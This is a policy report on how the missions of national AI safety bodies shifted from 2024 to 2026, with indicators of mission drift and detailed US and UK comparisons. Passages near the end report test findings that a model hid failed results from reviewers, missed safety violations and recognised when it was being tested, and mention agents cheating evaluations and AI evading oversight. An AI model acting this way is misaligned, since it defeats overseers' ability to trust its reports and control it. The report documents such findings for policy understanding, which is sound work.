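# How the missions of government AI safety bodies changed in the EU, Japan, Korea, Canada and other countries, 2024 to 2026

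## What government AI safety bodies are and what they were founded to do

A government AI safety body is a public institute or office that studies, tests or regulates the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. By early 2025 the European Union, Japan, Singapore, Canada, South Korea and France also had such bodies, and India and Australia founded institutes later. Most are small and cannot compel anyone to do anything. Their job is to find out what the most capable AI models of the day, called frontier models, can do and how they might cause harm, and to tell ministers, companies and the public what they learn.

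### Why governments wanted their own testers

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) traces these bodies to a taskforce on advanced AI models that the British government announced in April 2023 and turned into the AI Safety Institute that November. The change coincided with an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including China, and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). They saw particular dangers in frontier AI, from deliberate misuse and from unintended loss of control, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology. They undertook to develop "relevant public sector capability" and to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety, but did not promise to found institutes.

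*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) sets out the UK government's case for a state body. Only a few private organisations were evaluating the most advanced systems, mostly inside the companies that built them, and no outsider could verify the results. Some tests also required secret knowledge that only a state holds, for instance about weapons. The government wanted to stop developers "marking their own homework", as its *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* put it. The new institute's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances.

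The founding paper gave the institute only the taskforce's safety work. The taskforce had also been responsible for finding uses for AI in public services and strengthening Britain's own AI capabilities, but ministers kept those jobs in the parent department. They expected safer AI to speed up adoption, but promoting AI was not the institute's task. Several other governments never separated safety work from promoting AI.

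### What the work consists of

Testing, or evaluation, is the core of it. The British founders planned to begin with four areas:

- whether a model would help someone commit cybercrime, run a disinformation campaign or acquire a weapon;
- how AI affects society, for example through biased outputs or manipulation;
- whether a system's safeguards hold when testers attack them, either with automated tools or by hand;
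- whether a model shows abilities that could lead to a loss of control, such as deceiving its operators, copying itself or adapting to attempts to stop it.

They also limited the institute's role, so that it would never certify a system as safe or take part in decisions about release. Its access to the models depended on pledges by the companies. Araujo and colleagues suspect that its government status helped it get access, since a company that refused had reason to fear stricter rules. The British body, now called the AI Security Institute, still lists testing before public release and advice to policymakers among its main activities.

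Other bodies focused more on guidance. Japan's institute published two guides in September 2024, one on what to look for in a safety evaluation and one on red teaming, in which testers attack a system as an adversary would. Two months earlier, the American institute had issued draft guidance on how developers can manage the risk of misuse.

Canada chose to fund research, and its institute started with C$50 million over five years and two streams of work, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024). The research organisation CIFAR pays Canadian and foreign scientists to pursue questions of their own choosing, while the National Research Council carries out government-directed projects in cybersecurity and other fields. The institute's mandate also included testing models, but The Logic, a Canadian business news outlet,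 reported at the launch that officials had not yet decided which risks to test for or whether to test models before release.

### Institutes, coordinating offices and one regulator

The bodies differ most in what they can require others to do. UK AISI (the British institute, under both its names) and US CAISI (the American institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation) began as research institutes without legal powers. So did the Korean institute, which opened inside the state research institute ETRI. Its first director, Kim Myung-joo, promised "a collaborative institution, not a regulatory agency", as quoted in The Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"*. In the same remarks he added a commercial aim, promising that Korean AI companies would meet no obstacles when they expanded abroad.

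Coordinating offices do little research and mainly organise the work of others. The Japan AI Safety Institute (2024), or J-AISI, stated in an early presentation that it "is not an R&D organization". Ten ministries and five state-affiliated organisations founded it, according to J-AISI's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2024* (2025). Its secretariat is in the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), and a council of ministries directs it. Japan's economy ministry, METI, already listed the National Police Agency and the Ministry of Defense among the participating ministries in its announcement, *Launch of AI Safety Institute* (2024).

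France's INESIA is a looser body still, grouping four existing organisations: the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria, the testing laboratory LNE, and PEReN, a government centre of expertise on digital regulation. It has no legal personality. An interviewee in Inria's *On the importance of a national AI strategy* says it works under the DGE, the economy ministry's directorate for business, and the SGDSN, the secretariat for defence and national security. LNE (2025) gives INESIA's purpose as national security in the AI domain and public trust, so it had a security mission from the start.

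Canada and Singapore fall somewhere between these arrangements. The Government of Canada's *Question Period Note*, a briefing for ministers facing parliament, describes a small policy office that works through agreements with CIFAR and the research council. According to NTU's *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute* (2024), Singapore's infocomm and media authority, IMDA, designated an existing university centre as the national institute rather than creating a new organisation. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *About Us* describes the centre's task as testing and evaluation that help fill gaps in "global AI safety sciences".

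The EU AI Office is the only one of these bodies that enforces law. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) gave it the job of implementing the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, which was then close to adoption. The Office develops tests for general-purpose AI models (the Act's term for models that can do many different tasks) and investigates possible breaches of the rules on them. From the start, its mandate also included supporting the faster development and use of trustworthy AI that contributes to "the competitiveness and the economic growth of the Union", which appears in the decision one article before the detailed list of enforcement tasks.

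### What the bodies agreed on together

Governments took up the idea of a network at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. In the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), they backed the creation of safety institutes, research programmes and "other relevant institutions including supervisory bodies", a phrase broad enough to include regulators. Ten countries and the EU also endorsed a non-binding annex, the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). Its signatories called safety "a key element in furtherance of responsible AI innovation" and said they hoped to build a network to speed up the science of AI safety. They listed possible steps, such as exchanging information about models' capabilities and risks, monitoring incidents and creating evaluations jointly.

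The International Network followed in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. Germany and Italy had signed in Seoul but did not join; Kenya had not signed and did. In the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024), the members described themselves as technical organisations that aim to advance AI safety and to "help governments and society understand the risks posed by advanced AI systems". They set four priorities:

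- **Research:** to "advance research on risks and capabilities of advanced AI systems" and share the most relevant results.
- **Testing:** to work towards "common best practices for testing advanced AI systems", possibly through joint exercises.
- **Guidance:** to "facilitate shared approaches such as interpreting tests of advanced systems".
- **Inclusion:** to involve countries from every region, rich and poor, and give them usable information and technical tools.

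Each of the four includes the words "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", so the members kept considerable freedom. Security appears in the statement beside safety, inclusivity and trust, and innovation appears twice, but national security and competitiveness do not appear. This wording is the common baseline for judging later changes, including the Network's change of name in December 2025.

Some members had no institute at the time of the San Francisco meeting. France joined ten weeks before it inaugurated INESIA, and the Korean institute held its opening ceremony six days after the meeting. Australia took part without an institute, and the Canadian AI Safety Institute names Australia's industry department as its partner in a memorandum on joint safety work. Kenya had no institute either, and *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) proposes building on Kenya's membership by creating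 a single institute for Africa.

| Body | Founded | Host | Legal basis | Founding purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | November 2023 | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Government policy paper; no powers | Minimise surprise from advances in AI | UK government |
| US CAISI | November 2023 (announced) | Standards institute NIST, Department of Commerce | Unit of NIST; no regulatory powers | Tests and guidelines for advanced AI | Araujo and colleagues |
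| EU AI Office | January 2024 | European Commission, digital directorate | Commission decision, then the AI Act | Enforce the AI Act; support uptake and growth | European Commission |
| J-AISI | 14 February 2024 | IPA, with the Cabinet Office and ministries | Joint decision of ministries | Examine methods and standards for safety evaluation | METI |
| Singapore's institute | 22 May 2024 | Digital Trust Centre, with IMDA | Designation by IMDA | Safe development and deployment of AI | NTU |
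| Canadian institute | 12 November 2024 | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | Government decision and research agreements | Understand the risks of advanced AI and develop remedies | Government of Canada |
| Korean institute | 27 November 2024 | ETRI | Part of ETRI; no AI law yet in force | Safety research; help for firms going abroad | The Asia Business Daily |
| INESIA | 31 January 2025 | DGE and SGDSN | No legal personality | National security and public trust | LNE |
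| Australia | No institute in November 2024 | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | None of its own | Member of the Network | International Network of AI Safety Institutes |
| Kenya | No institute in November 2024 | Government-mandated office | None of its own | Member of the Network | International Network of AI Safety Institutes |

India attended the Bletchley summit but was not among the Network's founding members.

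### Safety, security and the problem of a moving baseline

A mandate is the formal instructions a government gives a body, whether in a law, a decision, a cabinet plan or a mission statement. Mission drift is a lasting shift in the body's aims or work away from those it was founded with, and it can happen without anyone rewriting the mandate. Detecting drift requires knowing what the founders meant, but they did not agree on the meaning of "safety".

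Safety, in the broad sense common in the field, means preventing harm from AI, including accidents, bias, misuse and loss of human control. Security means protection against hostile acts, such as cyberattacks or weapons made with AI's help, and against threats to the state. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) distinguishes the two by intention, treating unintended harm as a safety problem and deliberate exploitation as a security problem, and places much misuse in both categories. The British founders, by contrast, included deliberate harms under safety and used "AI security" only for protecting AI systems themselves from attack. Under their definitions, testing whether a chatbot would help a terrorist build a weapon was safety work.

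J-AISI has an official definition, which it restated almost unchanged in the Japan AI Safety Institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026). AI safety there is a state, resting on a human-centric approach, with four elements:

- safety and fairness, to reduce physical, psychological and economic risks to society;
- privacy, to prevent improper use of personal data;
- security, against vulnerabilities and outside attack;
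- transparency, through systems that people can verify and through appropriate information.

The definition is partly circular because it lists safety as one of its own components. It treats security as part of safety rather than as a competing goal. It does not mention loss of control, one of the main concerns at Bletchley, whereas the Canadian institute's stated goal covers systems that may "hinder human oversight". Under their own governments' definitions, a Japanese official checking a company's training data for personal information and a British researcher testing whether a model can copy itself were both doing AI safety work.

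J-AISI's founders also told it to set its scope "flexibly" in light of global trends, and to promote innovation as well as reduce risk, so its work can change considerably without breaking its mandate. In February 2025, four months before the American institute dropped "safety" from its name, J-AISI observed similar flexibility in the United States, which had already extended the scope of AI safety to national security. A mention of growth or security in a later plan is therefore weak evidence of drift by itself, at least for the Japanese, EU and French bodies. Changes in the balance between aims, in legal duties or in the staff's actual work are stronger evidence.

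The two founding institutes, in Britain and the United States, both changed their names in 2025, with the British one replacing "safety" with "security". *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes the British change as a narrowing from broad AI safety to national security. *Position* (2026) compares both renamings with the titles of the international summits, which went from "Safety" at Bletchley to "Action" in Paris and "Impact" in Delhi. It interprets these changes as having separate causes but all leading away from checking for catastrophic risks before release as the main public aim. This evidence covers institutes in only two countries, so it does not show whether bodies elsewhere changed in the same way.

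## How to recognise a change of mission, with the American and British cases

The American and British governments both removed "safety" from their institutes' names in 2025, but the institutes changed in different ways. By the end of 2026, the American one had a duty to oppose foreign regulation of American technology, while the British one's directors were warning their prime minister that AI could advance beyond human control. Readers therefore need a test based on more than names to tell whether bodies elsewhere followed either one.

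### Three kinds of change

A mission narrows when a body stops covering a risk it was founded to cover. British ministers narrowed UK AISI's mission when they told it not to work on bias. Displacement happens when a new aim, such as growth or national power, replaces preventing harm as the body's first priority. Addition is milder, because the body takes on a new aim without weakening the old one.

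An addition can turn into displacement without anyone deciding that it should. If a government gives fifty testers a second job but no more money, they have to take time from the first, even though the written mandate shows only an addition. In other cases, a minister announces a new direction but the staff carry on as before.

The founders of the British body already counted hostile misuse as a safety problem, so more security work is not by itself any of these kinds of change. It would narrow the mission only if the testers gave up other work to do it, such as research on whether models obey their developers.

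### Seven indicators and how to rate them

Each indicator compares a body's founding documents with its latest ones. An original aim, such as the EU AI Office's aim of promoting growth, therefore counts as a change only if the body now gives it more or less weight.

The evidence for a body's **stated purpose** is its founding decision, its current mission statement and the reasons ministers give for changing that mission. These can mislead, because a minister will stress growth to investors and protection after a cyberattack, and a mission statement can stay on a website for years after the work has changed. The aims an official text lists first and the duties it gives the body are better evidence than its adjectives.

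To see whether the risks a body covers have changed, one can compare its earlier and later lists of risks item by item. Officials often introduce these lists with "such as" or "including", so a risk missing from the later list may still be within the body's scope. Another part of government may also have taken over that risk, in which case the body's mission has narrowed but the state still covers it.

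**Legal basis and powers.** A change in the law is strong evidence of a change of mission, because legislators must vote for it in public and a later government needs another vote to undo it. But most AI safety bodies have no powers to lose, so this indicator will usually show nothing for them. A government can also put pressure on companies through a different ministry without changing the institute's legal position.

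The ministry that hosts an AI safety body usually influences its appointments, budget and priorities. A move from a science ministry to a defence or business ministry may therefore indicate a change of mission, but governments also merge and rename whole departments for reasons unrelated to AI.

A body's budget and staffing are evidence of the government's priorities, because ministers could have spent the money elsewhere. The budget figure has to be for the body itself, since announcements tend to combine several programmes or years, and an institute's share of the total can be small.

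**Published work.** A year or more of reports, test results and guidance shows what the staff have been doing. But these appear late, and a body that does more secret work will publish a smaller share of its work. For example, an institute could appear to do little on weapons even if nearly all its testing concerned them.

Agreements with companies are evidence of **access to unreleased models**, and tests completed before release are stronger evidence. But access only shows that a body can test, since a government could use it to look for dangerous behaviour or to measure its companies' lead over foreign rivals.

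The rule for each indicator has three grades:

| Indicator | Held | Mixed | Moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | Understanding or preventing harm keeps its founding place | A new aim stands beside it | A new aim stands above it |
| Risks covered | All founding areas remain | Part of an area is gone | A whole area is gone |
| Legal basis and powers | Safety duties and powers are the same or stronger | Lawmakers delayed or reduced some | Lawmakers repealed the main ones |
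| Host ministry | The same host, or one with a similar job | A growth or defence ministry gained a say | A growth or defence ministry took over |
| Money and staff | Resources for safety work keep pace with duties | Resources are flat while duties grow | Resources fall or go to another aim |
| Published work | New work appears on the main founding areas | New aims take a visible share | New aims supply most of the output |
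| Access to unreleased models | Testing before release continues or grows | Access was interrupted or became conditional | Access ended |

We rate an indicator "unclear" when the evidence cannot settle the rating. A body has drifted if its purpose or its list of risks has moved, the change has lasted a year, and at least one indicator that is harder to change (powers, money and staff, published work, or access) is rated "mixed" or "moved". The ratings are our judgement, and a careful reader could defend a different one in several places.

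### The United States: a new aim above the old one

On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) carried the heading "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". CIO Dive, a news site for technology managers, quoted Lutnick's reasons the same week. His practical reason was that the department would use its expertise to understand what fast-developing systems could do and to find "vulnerabilities and threats" in those built in America and abroad. He also gave a political reason. "For far too long," he said, "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", and such standards would no longer limit innovators.

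The institute never had regulatory powers, and its guidance on misuse was a voluntary draft, so it had no binding standards to remove. Lutnick's complaint is better evidence of what he wanted the institute to stand for than of anything it had done to companies.

The task list is more informative. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* is the current official page of US CAISI, under a name that the government gave it in 2026. It describes the centre as "industry's primary point of contact within the U.S. government" for testing and joint research, and sets out six tasks:

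- write guidelines on measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and help industry develop voluntary standards;
- make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security;
- assess American and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign ones and the state of international competition;
- look for security flaws and foreign influence in adversaries' systems, including backdoors (hidden ways in);
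- coordinate evaluations with the defence, energy and homeland security departments, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies;
- represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", and help secure "U.S. dominance" of international standards.

The evaluations of dangerous capabilities continue the centre's founding work, but assessing the state of competition and lobbying against other countries' rules do not. Lobbying has little to do with finding out whether a model is dangerous. It could also create a conflict of interest, because a test result that alarmed foreign regulators might lead to the regulation the centre has to oppose.

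NIST, the American standards institute that houses the centre, also limits which risks it evaluates. The centre's evaluations are to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The list omits bias and other effects on society. It also omits unintended loss of control, which the American government had joined others in naming as a danger at Bletchley in 2023. "Such as" leaves some room for other risks, but "demonstrable" makes loss of control harder to include, because a tester can show today that a model writes working attack code but can only argue about whether a later model would resist correction.

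Observers immediately disagreed about the renaming. Carvao (2025), writing for Harvard's Kennedy School, called it a pivot from long-term risk and public accountability to "innovation, speed, and global competitiveness above all". Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that favours AI safeguards, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" and credited support from both parties (MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). Both were partly right, because Carvao was judging the stated purpose, which did change, while the group was judging the testing function, which survived and stayed in NIST. Both wrote within weeks of the announcement, before the centre had done much under its new name.

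The centre's later work contains both strands and covers more than its written list of risks. NIST's list of publications includes an evaluation of several models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, and in 2026 the centre assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download) from another Chinese company, Z.ai. Such assessments can serve both security and competition. But the centre has also published on AI agents that cheat in evaluations, a problem of model behaviour that any safety institute would recognise. In late 2026 NIST asked for public comments on the centre's draft on measuring "uplift", the extra ability people gain by using AI, and announced practices for handling incidents during a model's training and evaluation.

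The host has not changed. NIST (2025) confirmed in slides for its advisory committee that the centre would "continue to operate within NIST". The slides' sentence about industry's point of contact is almost identical to the one on the current page, which has "SI", for "super intelligence", in place of "AI". This is good evidence that the purpose set in June 2025 has lasted. The second renaming followed a general change of vocabulary. Terrill (2026) reported in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* that the federal government had adopted "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", though some experts found the new term more aspirational than accurate.

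There is less evidence about funding. Granted AI's *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire*, a vendor's blog post, puts the centre's funding at $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, the same as in each of the two previous years, out of $55 million for AI work at NIST. If that is right, the centre took on assessments of foreign systems and international representation with no increase in its core budget. NIST as a whole also gained economic tasks. Its March 2026 slides list efforts to speed the adoption of national AI standards and to measure how much AI raises productivity at realistic tasks (NIST, 2026).

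Testing before release became more important. Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI* describes agreements under which the three companies give the centre their frontier models before public release. The centre already had partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI. The article cites NIST as saying that more than 40 evaluations have been completed, some on models that remain unreleased.

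The White House then built a wider system of review around such tests. In a June 2026 executive order, President Trump called for a "voluntary framework" giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but in October Lawfare, an American legal publication, described the result as a licensing system in practice. Also in June, the Commerce Department, which oversees the centre, used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. The centre's agreements remain formally voluntary, but a company considering refusing a test now has to consider how the department might respond.

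The White House decided not to publish the framework, as *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) noted in August, so outsiders cannot tell how much of this review falls to the centre. NIST assigns it unclassified evaluations and coordination with the defence and intelligence agencies, which suggests that classified tests happen elsewhere. The secrecy also makes access weaker evidence of the centre's mission, because a larger testing role could mean either that safety work has recovered its place or that the government wants early knowledge of strategic technology. The Atlantic Council's *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?* (2026) argues more broadly that frontier AI is exposing limits in both current testing and the way the United States governs new risks.

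US CAISI's mission thus underwent displacement and narrowing at the same time. The mission is now framed around serving industry and American competitiveness, and the task list does not include loss of control or harms to society. The testers stayed in NIST and gained access to more models.

### Britain: fewer topics, the same core

Britain renamed its institute first. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. According to the government's announcement, it would concentrate on the most serious risks, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It would also set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office, the interior ministry. Kyle added that the institute's work would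 not change.

He was mostly right about the work, but his own announcement contradicts him on bias. When the founders described the institute's four areas of testing in 2023, they gave biased outputs as an example of AI's effects on society. The mandate no longer includes bias. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* calls the British change a narrowing to national security. The mission did narrow, but the paper overstates how much. The AI Security Institute still describes its mission as equipping governments with "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI", which is close to the founding aim of minimising surprise. It evaluates risks to public safety as well as national security, and works on "safeguards, alignment, and control". Alignment means making a model's behaviour match what its developers intend, and control means keeping a model from doing harm even if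 alignment fails.

The institute also continued some of its work on society. It ran large experiments on how conversational AI persuades people, and *Science* published the results. The founders had listed manipulation alongside bias. Other parts of government deal with many of the harms that AI does to individuals. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), the AI minister spoke of his ban on using AI to make intimate images of people without their consent. He presented such measures as the government's work and the institute as its source of technical expertise. That division reduces the effect of the narrowing without reversing it, since a ban on one kind of image does not replace research on whether a hiring model treats applicants fairly.

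#### The Alignment Project

In July 2025, five months after the renaming, UK AISI launched the Alignment Project, the clearest sign that security had not displaced its older concerns. The fund of about £15 million was for research on how to keep advanced AI systems acting as their developers intend. It offered grants of up to £1 million as well as computing power, and its partners included the Canadian institute, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. An institute that cared only about terrorists and hackers would have little reason to fund this research, because it addresses dangers that exist even when every user is honest, such as a model that deceives its own developer.

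The AI Security Institute still publishes research on loss of control as well as hostile misuse. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, calls monitorability, the extent to which a monitor can catch a system misbehaving, a priority research area. It reports, based on testing before release, that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published a day earlier, examines whether OpenAI's models could break into a simulated company network by themselves.

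#### Staff, money and ministries

UK AISI has over 100 technical staff and describes itself as "scaling quickly". The government's 2026 budget gave £500 million to purposes including testing frontier AI, AI-based cyber defences, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Only part of that can go to the institute, and the Prime Minister's Office did not specify how much. The total is therefore better evidence that ministers care about AI risk than that safety research is growing.

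The institute also works close to the prime minister. Until the end of September 2026, its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the prime minister's adviser on AI. She then became the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to a government AI taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Her earlier government work had covered safety, national security and economic growth, and the AI minister thanked her for helping to set up "AI Growth Zones". Her work thus combined aims that the founders had divided between the institute and its parent department, although growth did not become the institute's task.

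The institute still describes itself as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. By October 2026, however, the Cabinet Office and a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade were publishing the AI minister's speeches. If the institute has moved into a business department, that change of parent would matter for this comparison.

#### The defence measures of October 2026

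The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) describes measures the government announced on 12 October 2026. Much of the package was ordinary cybersecurity, such as extending two pilots in which frontier models had helped find and fix over a thousand possible weaknesses in government systems. But ministers also said they would explore changes to a cybersecurity bill to protect essential services from loss of control, which they defined as autonomous AI systems evading human oversight. They planned to look at how operators could report near misses as well as incidents. UK AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency, began working out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision.

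These were mostly plans to explore, examine and prepare, so they carry much less weight than a law. They are still evidence against the idea that "security" had come to mean protection from hostile people alone. A hospital's systems could fail because an AI agent pursued its task in an unexpected way, and ministers now treated that possibility as a matter of national defence. The institute also gained new duties, as it was to help plan the response to emergencies as well as study risks in advance.

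#### The letter of 29 November 2026

Seven weeks later the institute's directors wrote a four-page letter to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, who asked them to publish it. *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (De Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) addressed a risk from Bletchley's original list. Burnham read two passages to a parliamentary committee on 30 November, and they appear in a committee member's transcript, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). The directors wrote that AI companies now use AI to build their next models, and that there is evidence this speeds up development. They called it "highly uncertain" how far this will go, including whether AI could build more capable AI with no human involvement (recursive self-improvement). They "believe, though remain highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance "faster than the ability to oversee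 and control them".

The directors based their argument on three observations. First, AI capabilities are rising quickly. The institute had found that the length of cyber tasks AI could finish on its own was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 in under five, according to *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026). Second, companies are handing over more of their research to AI. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026), an article on a small technology site that quotes the letter at length, gives Anthropic's own estimate that AI led 26 percent of its research by August, up from less than 1 percent six months earlier. Third, the means of control are not keeping up. In a passage quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the directors wrote that current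 safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence they will suffice for much more capable systems.

Test results supported the last of these points. Faisal reports that the institute found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra hid failed results from reviewers. When the model reviewed transcripts, it missed known safety violations in 19 percent of them, and in 51 percent when it could also read the chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it acts. In 85 percent of runs, the model suspected it was being tested. This matters for every institute that relies on evaluations, because a model that recognises a test may behave better during it than afterwards.

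The letter is only a statement, and an institute that warns of danger may also gain money and influence by doing so. It still carries more weight than a ministerial speech because it rests on the institute's own measurements and the directors stated their uncertainty. They also used a rare direct warning to the prime minister to raise oversight and control, 21 months after ministers had supposedly shifted the institute's focus to criminals and hostile states.

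Burnham backed them. He announced a cabinet committee on AI that he would chair, and said humans must always keep control of AI systems. He asked companies to work with the institute on new standards, offered its expertise to other countries, and promised to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies. In the committee, he credited Rishi Sunak, the former prime minister who founded the institute, with creating "a global asset". None of this gave the institute new legal powers.

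#### What British critics want

In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) judge the institute highly effective but point out that it cannot compel a company to share a model. In September 2026 the institute lost access to new models for 17 days after a request from the White House. They propose that it rely less on testing before release and help build a British market in AI assurance, meaning tests and certificates that show customers a product can be trusted. They acknowledge that this would take the institute beyond its current work as a security research body and would require a deliberate political decision.

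Their proposal would give the institute a commercial aim, which it has so far avoided. At first this might only add to its mission, since independent assurance can reduce harm, but helping domestic firms win contracts could in time compete with frank testing for the same scarce staff. Cavanaugh and Camilleri see the danger of overstretch and advise the institute against becoming a research funder or leading the use of AI in public services. But the institute already funds research through the Alignment Project, so if ministers followed the advice strictly, they would shrink one of the clearest signs that its original mission survived.

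### Similar names, different changes

| Indicator | US CAISI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | Moved: service to industry and competitiveness frame the work | Held: scientific understanding of AI risks |
| Risks covered | Moved: no line on loss of control or effects on society | Mixed: bias and free speech gone, manipulation and control kept |
| Legal basis and powers | Held: agreements still voluntary | Held: still no power to compel |
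| Host ministry | Held: NIST | Unclear: departments reorganised |
| Money and staff | Mixed: reportedly flat while tasks grew | Held, on thin evidence: over 100 technical staff and a new research fund |
| Published work | Mixed: assessments of Chinese models beside safety research | Held: misuse, persuasion and oversight |
| Access to unreleased models | Held: more companies, over 40 evaluations | Mixed: a 17-day interruption, then restored |

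By the rule above, US CAISI drifted and UK AISI did not, although UK AISI's mission narrowed. The American result depends on using the official task list to judge purpose and risks. Someone who gave most weight to what the testers do could reasonably call the American case an addition, especially if the unpublished framework relies heavily on them. The evidence for the British result is stronger on the institute's purpose and published work than on its funding and host department.

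The two cases differ partly in the words that replaced "safety". Security had been part of the British institute's job since its founding, so the new name emphasised one part of the old mission. The American body's new name included "innovation", which it had not previously existed to promote. Kyle and Lutnick also wanted different things from the change. Kyle promised continuity and described the change as a sharper focus on grave risks, whereas Lutnick associated the old approach with censorship and excessive regulation.

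How each government divided the work also mattered. In 2023 British ministers left the promotion of AI to the institute's parent department, so after the renaming they could pursue growth there without rewriting the institute's purpose. In the United States, Lutnick made the testing body itself industry's main contact. A government that wants both growth and safety can therefore keep the testers' mission largely intact by giving the commercial work to someone else, but several of the other bodies were founded to do both jobs.

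## Dropping the word safety: what new names show and what they hide

In the first week of December 2025, the ten members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes met in San Diego and renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. All the bodies compared here except India's belong to it. Several governments therefore agreed to drop "safety" from the network's name while keeping it in the names of their own institutes.

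### From refusal in Vancouver to agreement in San Diego

Some members had blocked a new name five months earlier, according to *AI safety institutes remain focused despite politics, South Korean official says* (Yoo, 2025), a report for the regulatory news service MLex. Members discussed the change at their July meeting in Canada, after the British and American institutes had changed their own names. Kim Myung-joo, head of the Korean institute, told MLex that the group would keep cooperating on safety research although national approaches were diverging. Britain was due to take over leadership of the group from the United States after November.

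By December the objectors had given way. *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name* (Hersey and Yoo, 2025) drew on a draft document that described the change as a "re-focus". A day later, *Global AI safety group rebranding reflects changing focus, South Korea says* (Yoo, 2025) traced it to "UK-led calls" to abandon the old label. Kim said the Network had to realign its priorities with the rapid changes in AI since its founding. That explanation fits almost any motive, because faster progress is as good a reason for more safety work as for less.

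The UK government's official account, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, also cites the need for the science of measurement to keep up with the pace of the technology. Ministers added an economic reason, that public trust is vital to the adoption of AI and so to new jobs and businesses. Nobody quoted in the announcement explained what was wrong with the word "safety".

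Britain became Network Coordinator, tasked with helping to shape the members' methods. The new title largely confirmed existing practice. The United States had been the first chair, but *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025), an article on the international law blog Opinio Juris, had already credited the British institute with leading or co-leading many of the Network's activities.

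### The founding aims, before and after

The network's general purpose changed most. In the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' 2024 mission statement, members promised to help people understand AI's risks and to "suggest solutions to address those risks in order to minimize harm". In UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published in February 2026, members wanted shared ways of understanding AI systems to "build trust and support confident adoption". The 2024 statement also mentioned innovation, but after harm, while the 2026 paper put adoption first.

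Of the four specific aims, testing survived best. The founders wanted common best practices for testing advanced AI, and writing them is now the Network's main work. The research aim covered "risks and capabilities" in 2024, but the later texts define the Network's task only as measuring and evaluating capabilities. Evaluators may still find that a capability is dangerous, but assessing risk is no longer part of the defined task.

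The founders' one example of guidance was a shared approach to interpreting test results. *Best Practice* (2026), the first guide from the Network (NAAIMES, by its new initials), explicitly leaves out the interpretation of results. The inclusion aim also shrank. The founders had promised to engage countries "at all levels of development" and to share tools with them. In February 2026 the nearest equivalent was technical advice that evaluations should consider different languages and cultures because safeguards may work differently in them.

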